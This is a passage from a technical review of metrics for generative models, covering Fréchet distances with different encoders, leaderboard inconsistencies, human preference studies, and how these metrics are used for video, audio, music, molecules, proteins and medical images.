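Drifting-L scores better than iMF-XL/2 only with Inception. iMF-XL/2 scores better even with ConvNeXt-v2, whose training also included ImageNet labels. iMF-XL/2 is therefore probably the better model in most respects that encoders can detect, although a preference study would be more convincing.

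A model can do better than another under most encoders and still have a worse average. A version of Drifting-L that generates pixels directly has a better distance than pMF-L under four of the six encoders, including DINOv2. But its FDr^6, which averages the ratios from all six, is worse than pMF-L's (10.51 against 9.09), mainly because its CLIP ratio is 26.49 against pMF-L's 14.81.

The DINOv2-based scores can also disagree with one another. Priming-L has a better FD-DINOv2 than DiT-XL/2, but slightly worse Chamfer distances in both directions. Vashist and colleagues take the Chamfer distances as evidence that models with one or a few steps still trail DiT-XL/2. For Priming-L, the difference in coverage is only 0.3%, which is repeatable but may be too small to notice. Without human ratings of the two models, it isn't clear that FD-DINOv2 is the misleading score.

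Recall gives a third order. It puts the one-step version of IMM above DiT-XL/2, at 0.38 against 0.35, despite IMM's FID of 8.11 and FD-DINOv2 of 384. Vashist and colleagues call this an inconsistency. They may be right, since scattered, poor samples enlarge the balls used to compute recall, but the higher score could also reflect real variety, because recall is not supposed to penalise unrealistic images.

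### The same model with different FIDs

The two 2026 leaderboards share 13 models, and Yang and colleagues report a higher FID for all of them, by 0.28 to 0.39. For example, SiT-XL/2 has an FID of 2.12 on their leaderboard and 1.74 on the other. That difference of 0.38 is larger than some of the gaps between competing models.

Sample size explains most of the difference. Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 images per model, and Vashist and colleagues generated 100,000. Both used the full ImageNet training set as the reference. If the bias is K/N, doubling the sample from 50,000 removes

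K/50,000 − K/100,000 = K/100,000

For random training photographs, K was about 42,000, which predicts a difference of 0.42. The observed differences are slightly smaller, perhaps because generated images are less varied than photographs. Small differences in software may also contribute.

Comparisons within each leaderboard are still fair, and both rank the 13 models in the same order, apart from ties. Comparing scores across the two is risky. Priming-L's score of 0.93 is better than the 1.01 that Yang and colleagues report for BAR-L, a model that generates images token by token, but with 50,000 images Priming-L would probably score between 1.2 and 1.3, worse than BAR-L.

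The two sample sizes also allow a rough version of FID-infinity. For pMF-H trained on the Inception distance, the FIDs are 0.72 and 0.39, so the estimate for unlimited images is

2 × 0.39 − 0.72 = 0.06

If the two evaluation programs otherwise agree, the Inception embeddings of this generator's images have almost the same mean and covariance as those of the training photographs. However, its CLIP distance is still ten times that of validation photographs.

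The FID ranking of DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL depends on who measures it. Their developers reported 2.27 for DiT-XL/2 and 2.26 for StyleGAN-XL, which puts StyleGAN-XL ahead by 0.01. DiT-XL/2 leads in two other evaluations. Stein and colleagues, who used only 50,000 real images as the reference, measured 2.80 for DiT-XL/2 and 2.91 for StyleGAN-XL, and Vashist and colleagues measured 1.92 and 2.09.

The name "FD-DINOv2" is also ambiguous, because Yang and colleagues used the large version of DINOv2 and Vashist and colleagues used the giant version. For seven models trained without FD-loss that both groups evaluated, distances are 25% to 45% higher with the giant version, but the models rank in the same order with either version.

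### A preference study of the newest models

Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person compared two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The voters didn't know which model had produced which grid. A model's preference score is its share of wins plus half its share of ties.

Three of the comparisons, one each from the pMF, iMF and JiT families, set a released generator against the same generator after FD-loss training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. Both grids in each comparison started from the same random noise. Voters preferred the trained version in all three. This supports the training method, but it doesn't show whether FID or FDr^6 is the better score, because training improved both in every pair. A useful test of the scores would compare two generators that they rank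 in opposite orders, such as a released JiT model and its version trained on Inception alone.

The other three comparisons set generators against real validation photographs, and in these the scores do disagree. The trained pMF-H is better than the photographs by FID (0.77 against 1.68) but worse by FDr^6 (1.89 against 1). Voters preferred the photographs, which supports FDr^6 on this point but doesn't show that it ranks generators correctly against each other.

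The six comparisons received almost 500 votes each on average, but votes from the same 17 people are not independent. Stein and colleagues had also criticised using image sets in such studies, because one bad picture can determine the vote for a whole set. Their own method lets researchers add new models later, because it compares every model's images with the same real photographs. Repeating it on the 2026 models would show whether FD-DINOv2 still matches human judgments now that the images are much better.

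### Image autoencoders

Many of these generators rely on an autoencoder, which compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers called a latent code. The generator learns to produce new codes, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into images. Developers often judge the autoencoder by its reconstruction FID, which compares real images with the same images after compression and decoding.

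A better reconstruction FID can come with a worse FID for the final generator. In *Reconstruction vs. Generation* (2025), Yao and Wang enlarged the latent code, and reconstruction FID improved from 0.49 to 0.18 while generation FID worsened from 20.3 to 45.8. Both scores use the same encoder and formula, so the conflict must come from the images. Reconstruction tests the decoder only on codes that come from real images. Generation also requires a second network to learn how those codes are distributed, and that network has more to learn when the code is larger.

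Someone who chose the autoencoder by reconstruction FID would therefore have picked the worse one for generation, at least for a generator of that size and training length. Interpolated FID, a variant proposed in March 2026, scores images decoded from codes that lie between those of real images. This is closer to how a generator uses the decoder, because a generator also produces codes that match no real image exactly.

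### Generators trained with DINOv2

Developers also make generation easier by using features from a pretrained network, often DINOv2. For example, REPA trains a diffusion model to match DINOv2 features in its internal activations, and RAE generates in a space of DINOv2 features. FD-DINOv2 could favour such models, just as FID apparently favours GANs trained with ImageNet classifiers.

The 2023 human study excluded generators that used outside training data, so none of the 41 it tested had learned from DINOv2. Its finding that FD-DINOv2 agrees with people might not hold for generators that have.

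One test is to compare SiT-XL/2 with and without REPA, using the ratios that Yang and colleagues report.

| Encoder | SiT-XL/2 | With REPA | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.26 | 0.85 | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 2.02 | 1.22 | 40% |
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 4.27 | 46% |
| MAE | 5.62 | 3.85 | 31% |
| SigLIP2 | 16.14 | 9.87 | 39% |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 12.65 | 28% |

The DINOv2 distance fell the most, which is consistent with a built-in advantage. But the other five distances fell by 34% on average, so most of the improvement also shows up with encoders that REPA did not use. The extra drop for DINOv2 is modest, and some of it may be a real gain that DINOv2 detects better. The two models also applied guidance differently during sampling, which could affect every row.

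RAE-XL is a more worrying case. Among the models on that leaderboard that did not use FD-loss, it has the lowest DINOv2 ratio, 2.11, compared with 3.29 for BAR-L. RAE-XL also scores better than BAR-L under MAE and SigLIP2, but BAR-L scores better under Inception, ConvNeXt-v2 and CLIP. A paper that reported only FD-DINOv2 would make RAE-XL look like the clear winner. The MAE and SigLIP2 results suggest that RAE-XL's lead isn't purely an artefact of its training, but the size of that lead under DINOv2 may be.

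FD-DINOv2 is therefore weaker evidence of quality for a generator that learned from DINOv2 than for one that didn't, and a comparison between the two kinds should include encoders that neither model used. This doesn't make FID the safer choice for generators that learned from DINOv2.

### Realism and usefulness

Realism matters most when people will look at the images. But developers also use generated images to train other programs, such as classifiers. Stein and colleagues warn that the model with the best FD-DINOv2 may not produce the best training data, though they didn't test this. They add that their results, which come from photographs of everyday objects, faces and rooms, may not carry over to medical or astronomical images.

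The strongly guided DiT-XL/2 is an example of how the two goals could conflict. It had the highest human error rate on ImageNet, so it would be a good choice for someone who wants a few convincing pictures. But its images varied about a third as much within each class as the training photographs did. A classifier trained on its pictures of dogs would learn from a narrower range of poses, backgrounds and lighting, and might do worse on real dogs.

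In the plankton experiment, a classifier that used a generator's internal features was less accurate when those features came from a checkpoint with a better FID. That result concerns the features of one small model rather than its images, so it can't show how well FID predicts the value of synthetic training images. The direct test is to train the same classifier or object detector on the same number of images from each generator and measure its accuracy on real photographs. Using the same number matters because adding synthetic images can change accuracy even if their quality stays the same.

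## Video, audio, molecules, proteins and medical images

Most encoders that replace Inception in other fields also learned a task unrelated to judging generated samples. They can miss properties that photographs lack, such as motion or the order of sounds. These gaps can be easier to test than FID's, because a researcher can distort the motion in a video while barely changing the quality of each frame.

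### Flicker in video

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses I3D, a network trained to classify video clips into 400 human actions, and takes its 400 class scores as the embedding. A single frame is often enough to identify the action. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* that only one class in the training videos contains a saxophone. I3D can therefore recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument, without learning how the player moves.

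Researchers warped the frames of real videos in two ways. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same warp. In the other, the warp changed from frame to frame, so the picture wobbled severely. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), for which lower is better, was 317.10 for the steady set and 310.52 for the wobbling one, although the researchers expect most people to find the steady videos closer to the originals. Each individual warp was slightly milder in the wobbling set, which may explain the 2% difference.

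In a larger test, Ge and colleagues applied warping and motion blur at five strengths, in steady and flickering versions matched for severity. They used FID on individual frames to check that the two versions had about the same frame quality, and the two FIDs never differed by more than about 1%.

| Videos | FVD, steady distortion | FVD, flickering distortion | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics (faces) | 354 | 367 | 3.6% |
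| Something-Something-v2 (handling objects) | 595 | 678 | 14.0% |
| Kinetics-400 (human actions) | 997 | 1,156 | 15.9% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 1,460 | 1,705 | 16.8% |
| Taichi-HD (tai chi) | 1,017 | 1,201 | 18.2% |
| Sky Time-lapse (clouds) | 211 | 286 | 35.7% |

FVD detects flicker, but the penalty is small, especially for faces. How large it should be is a matter of judgement. Researchers usually compare it with the distance computed using VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. When the distortion was warping, flicker raised the VideoMAE-v2 distance five times as much as the I3D distance.

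The training task seems to be the main reason for the difference in sensitivity. Ge and colleagues compared two smaller networks of the same size, trained on the same videos, one to fill in hidden parts and the other to name actions. The difference between these two accounted for most of the gain in sensitivity. The training data also matter. A version of VideoMAE-v2 fine-tuned on Something-Something-v2, where clips look alike and differ mainly in movement, was at least three times as sensitive to flicker as a version fine-tuned on ordinary action videos.

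### Still videos and real generators

Ge and colleagues also tested how low FVD could go without any motion. They generated 16,384 videos from each model and replaced each video with its first frame repeated 16 times. They then selected 2,048 of these still videos using the weighting method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used on images. For DIGAN, a GAN trained on time-lapse videos of skies, the original moving videos had an FVD of 157. A random set of still videos had an FVD of 231, but the selected set had 116, which is better than the moving videos.

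In the other nine combinations of model and dataset, the selected still videos never beat the moving ones, though one set came within 1%. Selection probably also favoured better-looking frames, because the output of some of these generators varies widely in quality. Selection had much less effect with VideoMAE-v2, where it lowered the score of the still DIGAN videos only from 408 to 363, far above the 175 of the moving ones.

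The two encoders also rank real generators differently. These are the distances for four models trained on the sky videos, with the motion-tuned version of VideoMAE-v2 in the last column:

| Generator | FVD with I3D | FVD with VideoMAE-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-V | 57 | 220 |
| PVDM | 60 | 143 |
| TATS | 126 | 213 |
| DIGAN | 157 | 175 |

StyleGAN-V ranks first of the four models with I3D and last with VideoMAE-v2. Ge and colleagues ran no rating study on these four, so the table doesn't show which order is right. They found a clearer case in longer videos. When they replaced the part of StyleGAN-V that controls motion with an older kind of network, 128-frame videos collapsed into repeated patterns. FVD with I3D still improved from 191 to 173, while the VideoMAE-v2 distance worsened from 333 to 617. Over 16 frames, both distances were better for the original model, so they disagreed only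 on clips long enough for the repetition to show.

Lee and Kim used their directional Fréchet distance to locate the effect of flicker in the two encoders' embeddings. They rebuilt the steady and flickering sets from 2,048 UCF-101 clips. They derived a group of "appearance" directions from the change between real and steadily distorted clips, and a group of "flicker" directions from the change between steady and flickering distortion. They then measured how much of the distance between the real and flickering clips lay along the ten leading directions of each group.

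| Encoder | Distortion | Share along appearance directions | Share along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Motion blur | 66% | 27% |
| I3D | Warping | 65% | 50% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Motion blur | 18% | 61% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Warping | 28% | 55% |

The two groups overlap, so one row adds up to more than 100%. Removing the overlap did not change the order for motion blur, but for warping with I3D, the order depended on which group kept the shared part.

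The same measurement on ModelScope, a text-to-video generator, gave a less dramatic result. With the motion-blur directions, appearance accounted for 29% of the generator's distance from real video under I3D and flicker for 15%, while each accounted for just under 10% under VideoMAE-v2. Appearance and flicker together accounted for 18% to 38% of the distance, depending on the encoder and the distortion. Most of the difference between ModelScope's clips and real ones is therefore not blur, warping or flicker of this kind, and an encoder that is more sensitive to flicker won't necessarily rank generators better.

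### What six audio encoders react to

The standard Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) uses VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds. Jeong compared it with five other encoders on 2,620 recordings of speech and 2,000 environmental sounds, altering the recordings in controlled ways and measuring the FAD between the altered and original sets. Raw values differed by more than a factor of 100 between encoders, so Jeong rescaled them:

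response = log(1 + FAD) / log(1 + largest FAD for that encoder in any test)

A response of 0 means that the alteration did not change the encoder's output, and 1 is that encoder's largest response in the experiment. The table averages the responses over each type of alteration.

| Encoder | Training task | Noise, muffling, echo | Large changes of pitch or timbre | Changed order | Small changes of pitch or speed |
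|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Filling in hidden parts | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| EnCodec | Compressing audio | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Learning speech without labels | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| VGGish | Classifying sounds | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| CLAP | Matching audio with text | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Whisper | Transcribing speech | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

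Whisper is only weakly sensitive to noise but strongly sensitive to cutting a recording into pieces and shuffling them, while EnCodec shows the opposite pattern. FAD needs one vector per clip, which for most of these encoders is the average of the vectors from successive moments. Averaging loses the order of the moments unless each vector carries some information about the moments around it. Jeong argues that training on transcription puts this information into the vectors and training on compression doesn't.

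The last column describes changes that a good metric should mostly tolerate, such as a shift of one semitone or a 10% change in speed. VGGish responds to them almost as strongly as to large changes of pitch or timbre. For an upward shift of one semitone, its response was 0.36, compared with 0.04 for Whisper. A developer who minimised ordinary FAD could therefore push a generator towards a narrow range of pitches and speeds. However, Whisper also barely responds to large changes in pitch, so its tolerance of small ones is a limited advantage.

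Some of Jeong's explanations go beyond the data. Across the six encoders, sensitivity to order and sensitivity to pitch and timbre have a correlation of −0.67. Jeong calls this strong, but with only six points, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Jeong also found that EnCodec's FAD on speech rose 32-fold when a filter removed everything above 6 kHz instead of 8 kHz, and attributed this to how EnCodec allocates its capacity. A simpler explanation is that the 8 kHz filter had almost nothing to remove, because the speech was sampled at 16 kHz and so contains nothing above 8 kHz. The study shows what each encoder is sensitive to, but it included no listeners, so it doesn't show which encoder's sensitivities best match human hearing.

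### Compressed recordings and listening tests

Biswas and Villemoes (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*, compared the distances with an existing listening test in which 66 people rated 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixed content after compression at low bitrates. For each compressed excerpt, Biswas and Villemoes computed FAD and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its embeddings over time and those of the original. The table gives the strength of the correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

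| Encoder | FAD | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| CLAP, standard version | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DAC, a better audio compressor (16 kb/s) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DACe, an improved DAC | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| OpenL3, music version | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| CLAP, music version | 0.85 | 0.76 |

As with images, changing the encoder affected FAD's correlation more than changing the formula did, by as much as 0.47 compared with at most 0.11. Biswas and Villemoes conclude that FAD consistently outperforms MMD, but EnCodec is an exception, as is one version of OpenL3 when the test excludes deliberately muffled recordings.

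Both versions of CLAP learned to match audio with text, but the music version correlates far better with the ratings, so the training task does not seem to be the only factor. Biswas and Villemoes attribute the difference to the music version's larger and more varied training data.

This is easier than judging a generator, because every compressed excerpt had a correct original to compare with and variety did not matter. FAD was first developed for a similar task, evaluating software that cleans up music recordings. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that the original work showed FAD followed people's ratings of distorted music better than older measures did, but that later studies found only a weak correlation with preferences for generated music.

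### MAUVE and generated music

The main evidence on generated music comes from *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, by Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025). They also proposed a different distance by adapting MAUVE, a score that other researchers introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human writing.

MAUVE replaces the fitted Gaussians with histograms. A clustering program sorts all the embeddings, real and generated, into groups of similar samples. P is the list of shares of the real samples that fall into each group, and Q is the same list for the generated samples. The next step mixes the two:

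R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

Each value of λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates

exp( −c × KL(Q ‖ R) ) and exp( −c × KL(P ‖ R) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the Inception Score also uses, and c is a positive constant. The first divergence is large if the generator often produces things that are rare in the real set, and the second is large if the real set contains things the generator rarely produces. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which is 1 when P and Q are identical and close to 0 when they have almost no groups in common. Comparing each list with a mixture keeps the divergences finite even if one set leaves a group empty.

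Suppose the real clips divide evenly between two groups and the generated ones divide 90% to 10%. With λ = ½, the mixture is 70% to 30%, and the two divergences are 0.116 and 0.087. A generator could match the mean and covariance of the real clips and still put the wrong proportion of clips in each group. MAUVE would detect that mismatch even though the Fréchet distance would be zero, but it can't detect differences within a group.

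Huang and colleagues computed MAUVE with MERT, a music encoder trained without labels, and took −ln(MAUVE) to turn the score into a distance, where lower is better. They call this distance the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD).

They chose this combination by using four series of increasingly damaged music, each with 11 levels. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The next table averages τ over six encoders, using the best layer of each.

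| Kind of damage | Fréchet distance | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Wrong notes and timing | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Generator forgets all but the last few moments | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Fewer different prompts (less variety) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

MAUVE's advantage over the Fréchet distance comes mostly from the series with wrong notes. The Fréchet distance did better on the generator with a short memory and about equally well on variety. Over the four series, MAD averaged 0.84 and the standard FAD with VGGish averaged 0.49. Precision and density, which are meant to measure fidelity, did poorly on almost everything except noise.

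### What listeners preferred

Huang and colleagues then collected MusicPrefs, a set of 2,520 comparisons between clips from seven open music generators. Listeners heard two clips made from the same prompt, which they did not see, and chose the better one for sound quality and, separately, for musicality. The table ranks the systems by all the votes combined and by each distance.

| System | Listeners | FAD with VGGish | FAD with CLAP | MAD |
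|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, large | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| MusicGen, medium | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen, small | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| MusicLDM | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AudioLDM2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

MAD ranks 17 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order as the listeners, for a Kendall's τ of 0.62, while FAD ranks 12 in that order, for a τ of 0.14. Huang and colleagues call MAD's correlation statistically significant, but their table gives p = 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

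All four of MAD's mistakes involve Stable Audio Open, which it ranks first and listeners ranked fifth. Without that system, MAD's order would match the listeners' order. Listeners put Stable Audio Open fourth for sound quality and sixth for musicality, so neither ranking explains why MAD puts it first. Its clips might be more varied or closer in style to the pop songs in the reference set, and a listener who hears two clips at a time can't judge either. Measuring variety separately for each system would test the first possibility.

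Replacing VGGish with CLAP made no difference to FAD's overall agreement with listeners. A version of CLAP did best in the compression study, but that study tested something different. An encoder can detect compression damage very well and still provide little information about whether a melody is good.

### Parts that don't fit the song

A small test in *PHALAR* (Marincione, Mancusi and colleagues, 2026) gave the opposite result for the two music encoders. Three generators each added a bass or drum part to existing songs, and 22 people rated how well the part fitted, from 1 to 5.

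| Generator | Listeners (higher is better) | FAD with CLAP | FAD with MERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moises | 3.04 | 0.350 | 10.6 |
| STAGE | 2.77 | 0.427 | 12.5 |
| Stable Audio ControlNet | 2.55 | 0.564 | 10.7 |

CLAP reproduces the listeners' order, while MERT, the encoder in MAD, swaps the last two systems. A random ordering of three systems would be correct one time in six, so this is weak evidence in favor of CLAP.

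Marincione and colleagues make a stronger argument that applies to both encoders. FAD compares the set of generated parts with the set of real parts, without accounting for which song each part belongs to. Shuffling the real drum tracks among the songs would leave the set of embeddings unchanged and FAD at zero, although in most songs the drums would no longer fit the other parts. No encoder that embeds each part separately can fix this. The same problem arises when a text-to-image model produces excellent pictures for the wrong prompts and the distance doesn't take the prompts into account.

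### Molecules

*Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (Preuer, Renz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the metric of the same name, abbreviated FCD. ChemNet takes a molecule written as text in SMILES notation and predicts the results of about 6,000 laboratory tests of biological activity. FCD uses the numbers in one of ChemNet's last layers as the embedding, so a chemical difference that affects none of those tests could be lost.

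Preuer and colleagues tested FCD on sets of real molecules that were each unusual in one way, such as poor resemblance to drugs, low variety, or activity against one protein. FCD rose clearly for all of them. A Fréchet distance computed from a list of chemical fragments also rose, but it separated the sets less sharply, especially the set active against one protein. Simple averages of chemical properties each missed some of the sets.

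FCD depends heavily on the number of molecules. Preuer and colleagues compared random sets of real molecules with a reference set of 200,000 others, so the true distance was zero.

| Molecules | Measured FCD | Predicted from sampling bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.41 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column applies the K/N rule from FID to both sets, giving K/N + K/200,000 with K = 2,100. The rule is inaccurate for very small sets. With 5 molecules, it predicts 420, but the measured value was 76. Still, a set of 500 real molecules scores worse than the best generator in the same paper, which reached 1.62 with 10,000 molecules.

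A generator's validity, the share of its output that describes chemically possible molecules, is easy to maximise without learning any chemistry. Preuer and colleagues wrote a program that produces valid molecules by stringing together carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms at random, but its FCD was 58.76, the worst in the comparison. Validity is still useful alongside FCD, because if a program discards invalid strings before computing FCD, the score doesn't reflect how many the generator produced.

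FCD can also rise when training goes as intended. Six models in the comparison had learned to produce molecules active against the dopamine receptor DRD2, and their FCDs ranged from 24 to 48. For both training methods with two saved checkpoints, the later checkpoint had the higher FCD. The reference set contained molecules of every kind, so a model that specialises will produce molecules that resemble it less. Preuer and colleagues suggest using a reference set that fits the purpose, which here would mean known DRD2-active molecules.

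FCD can also conflict with the training loss, which is harder to explain. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that write molecules one symbol at a time, and trained a separate model at each size. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode a molecule the model hasn't seen, so lower is better. On PubChem, a broad public database, increasing the model size from 5 million to 32 million parameters lowered the loss from 54.1 to 48.1 bits, but FCD worsened from 2.8 to 5.1. On two narrower collections, larger models had both lower loss and better FCD.

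Sampling error is far too small to explain the rise, since each FCD used 30,000 molecules. One possible explanation is that the loss is averaged only over real molecules, so it hardly changes if the model also generates absurd ones. Giving 5% of the model's probability to absurd molecules would add only log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits per real molecule to the loss, compared with an improvement of 6 bits. But one sample in twenty would then be absurd, which could shift the mean and covariance considerably. Inspecting the samples furthest from the reference would show whether this happened.

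Loss and FCD also ranked the notations differently. At 32 million parameters, models using SMILES had the lowest loss, but their FCD was 5.1, worse than the 2.4 and 2.9 of models using two other notations. Neither score predicted usefulness very well. When Balaji and colleagues fine-tuned the models to design molecules with specified properties, performance barely improved beyond 5 million parameters, although the loss kept falling up to a billion.

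### Proteins

Designers of new proteins mostly rely on designability, which scores one structure at a time. A program proposes a sequence of amino acids for the generated structure, a second program predicts how that sequence would fold, and the structure counts as designable if the prediction matches it to within 2 ångströms. A generator can do well on this test by producing little except alpha helices, compact spirals held together by bonds between nearby amino acids. Beta sheets are harder because they join distant parts of the chain.

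Faltings and colleagues introduced Protein FID to expose this loss of variety. It uses the structure encoder of ESM3, a large protein model, to compute a vector for each amino acid, then averages the vectors over the chain. As with audio, averaging discards the order along the chain except for what each vector already contains. Protein FID then reduces the average's 1,536 numbers to the 32 combinations that vary most across the real and generated proteins together. Because these combinations depend partly on the generated proteins, two generators are scored in slightly different spaces.

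Faltings and colleagues partly attributed the gap between generated and real proteins to missing beta sheets. Lee and Kim tested this by comparing 467 structures from the generator La-Proteina with 4,943 real ones. The generated structures were 71% helix and 5% beta strand, and 58% of them had no beta sheet. Yet the embedding direction that separates mainly-helix from mainly-sheet proteins accounted for only 5.5% of Protein FID.

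A single other direction accounted for 66%. Lee and Kim call it structural regularity, because it corresponds mostly to a shortage of coil, the irregular loops between helices and sheets. The average generated protein was 3.2 standard deviations from the average real one along this direction. The next direction accounted for 14% and involved how regular the spacing is along the backbone. The averages matched in that direction, but the generated proteins had only a twentieth of the variance of the real ones.

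Setting 66% against 5.5% exaggerates the contrast, because the first direction is by construction the one with the largest possible share, while the second was fixed in advance. The coil direction by itself is a fairer comparison. Its cosine similarity with the top direction is 0.46 in size, so it must account for at least

0.46² × 66% ≈ 14%

of the distance, which is still two and a half times the share of the helix-versus-sheet direction. The two also overlap strongly in the compressed space, since proteins with more helix tend to have less coil. The large helical bundles that Faltings and colleagues found to be influential may well raise Protein FID, but mainly because they are too regular.

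Protein FID therefore penalises the proteins that designability rewards, though for a somewhat different reason than its designers gave. A generator could lower its score considerably by adding irregular loops but no beta sheets. Lee and Kim studied one generator in detail, and another might have a different main fault.

### Medical images

Researchers often use FID to evaluate synthetic medical images, where it has the same problem as with images of faces. ImageNet has no classes for tumours or fractures, so Inception was not trained to distinguish a healthy scan from a diseased one.

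An encoder trained to diagnose scans should do better on disease, but by Jeong's argument it would miss other features. To give the same diagnosis for images from different machines, it has to learn to ignore each machine's characteristic noise and contrast. A score based on this encoder might then be good even for scans whose texture a radiologist would immediately find wrong. Inception might detect that texture, so the two encoders could easily rank a pair of generators in opposite orders.

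Even a perfect encoder leaves a problem that matters more in medicine than in most fields. Suppose 1% of real scans show a certain lesion, and the encoder places those scans 3 standard deviations away from healthy ones along some direction. A generator that never produces the lesion has an error of 0.03 in the mean along that direction and about 0.044 in the standard deviation. Its Fréchet distance is

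0.03² + 0.044² ≈ 0.003

A generator that includes the lesion but has 10% too little spread along the same direction scores 0.1² = 0.01, more than three times as much as the generator that omits the lesion. Lower scores are better, so the generator that omits the disease ranks higher. A hospital that wanted synthetic scans for training a detector would have to count the lesions separately.

### What carries over from one field to another

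In video and audio, as in images, the encoder usually matters more than the formula. In MusicPrefs, however, changing only the encoder left FAD's agreement with listeners at 0.14. Encoders trained without labels did well on flicker and wrong notes, but MERT's result on bass and drum parts, like SwAV's poor result on images, suggests that they aren't reliable everywhere.

Distances computed with I3D penalize flicker too little, while those computed with VGGish penalize small changes in pitch too much. A correction that works for one distance, such as switching to a more sensitive encoder, could therefore make another worse.

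The fields also differ in how a disagreement between scores can be settled. Viewers and listeners can compare two videos or two songs directly, though few studies ask enough people. Nobody can tell by looking at a new molecule whether it will bind to a receptor, and designability is itself computed with two neural networks. Settling a disagreement about molecules or proteins would require making the samples and testing them in a laboratory, which neither Balaji and colleagues nor Lee and Kim did.

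## Methods for handling disagreement between scores

To handle conflicting scores, researchers have proposed scoring fidelity and coverage separately, adding encoders, locating the difference, changing the reference set, repeating the training, or asking people. Most of these proposals include tests meant to show that the remedy works, but some of the tests are less convincing than they look.

### Density and coverage

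Density and coverage, the replacements for precision and recall that Naeem and colleagues proposed, both use balls around the real embeddings, each reaching to the k-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain a generated embedding. With M generated images,

density = (number of times a generated embedding falls inside a real ball) / (k × M)

Density and coverage have known expected values for a perfect generator. If real and generated images come from the same distribution, a generated image is equally likely to take any rank when it and the other N − 1 real images are sorted by distance from a given real image. It therefore falls inside that real image's ball with probability k/N. Over N balls that makes k hits on average, and density divides this count by k, so its expected value is 1. A ball stays empty only if the k nearest images are all real. With large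 sets of equal size, each of those images is real with probability of about 1/2, so coverage is about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.969 for k = 5. Precision and recall have no such formula. For two identical 64-dimensional Gaussians, Naeem and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, compared with 1.06 for density and 0.97 for coverage.

Adding the most unusual tenth or so of StyleGAN's images to the rest raised recall by 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%. As the share of zeros in a set of handwritten digits gradually increased, coverage fell steadily, but recall did not fall until zeros made up 90% of the set.

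An independent comparison by Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, was less favourable. They collected the known failures of such measures into simple artificial tests. In the 14 tests of whether a measure responds correctly to a known difference, density and precision each passed eight, and coverage and recall each passed five. Density and coverage did better at giving values near 0 or 1 when they should, with density passing eight of 13 tests and coverage seven, while precision passed two and recall four. All 12 measures in the study failed to detect a large difference in one dimension hidden among many identical ones. This could matter in practice because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, although an encoder may never produce distributions as simple as the artificial ones.

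Density has a further problem, which Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, derive. With very many samples, density approaches the average, over real images x, of the ratio g(x)/r(x), where g and r are the generated and real probability densities. Real images occur with density r, so the r cancels:

∫ r(x) × g(x)/r(x) dx = ∫ g(x) dx = 1

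With enough samples, density approaches 1 for any generator whose images all lie where real images also occur, however badly it distributes them. Real evaluations never have that many samples, and density reached about 200 in some of Räisä and colleagues' high-dimensional tests, so a higher value isn't always better. Fox and colleagues compared density with the human error rates that Stein and colleagues had collected. The correlation was positive for nine ImageNet models but strongly negative for 13 CIFAR-10 models. The Fréchet distance on the same DINOv2 embeddings had a correlation of at least 0.7 on both datasets.

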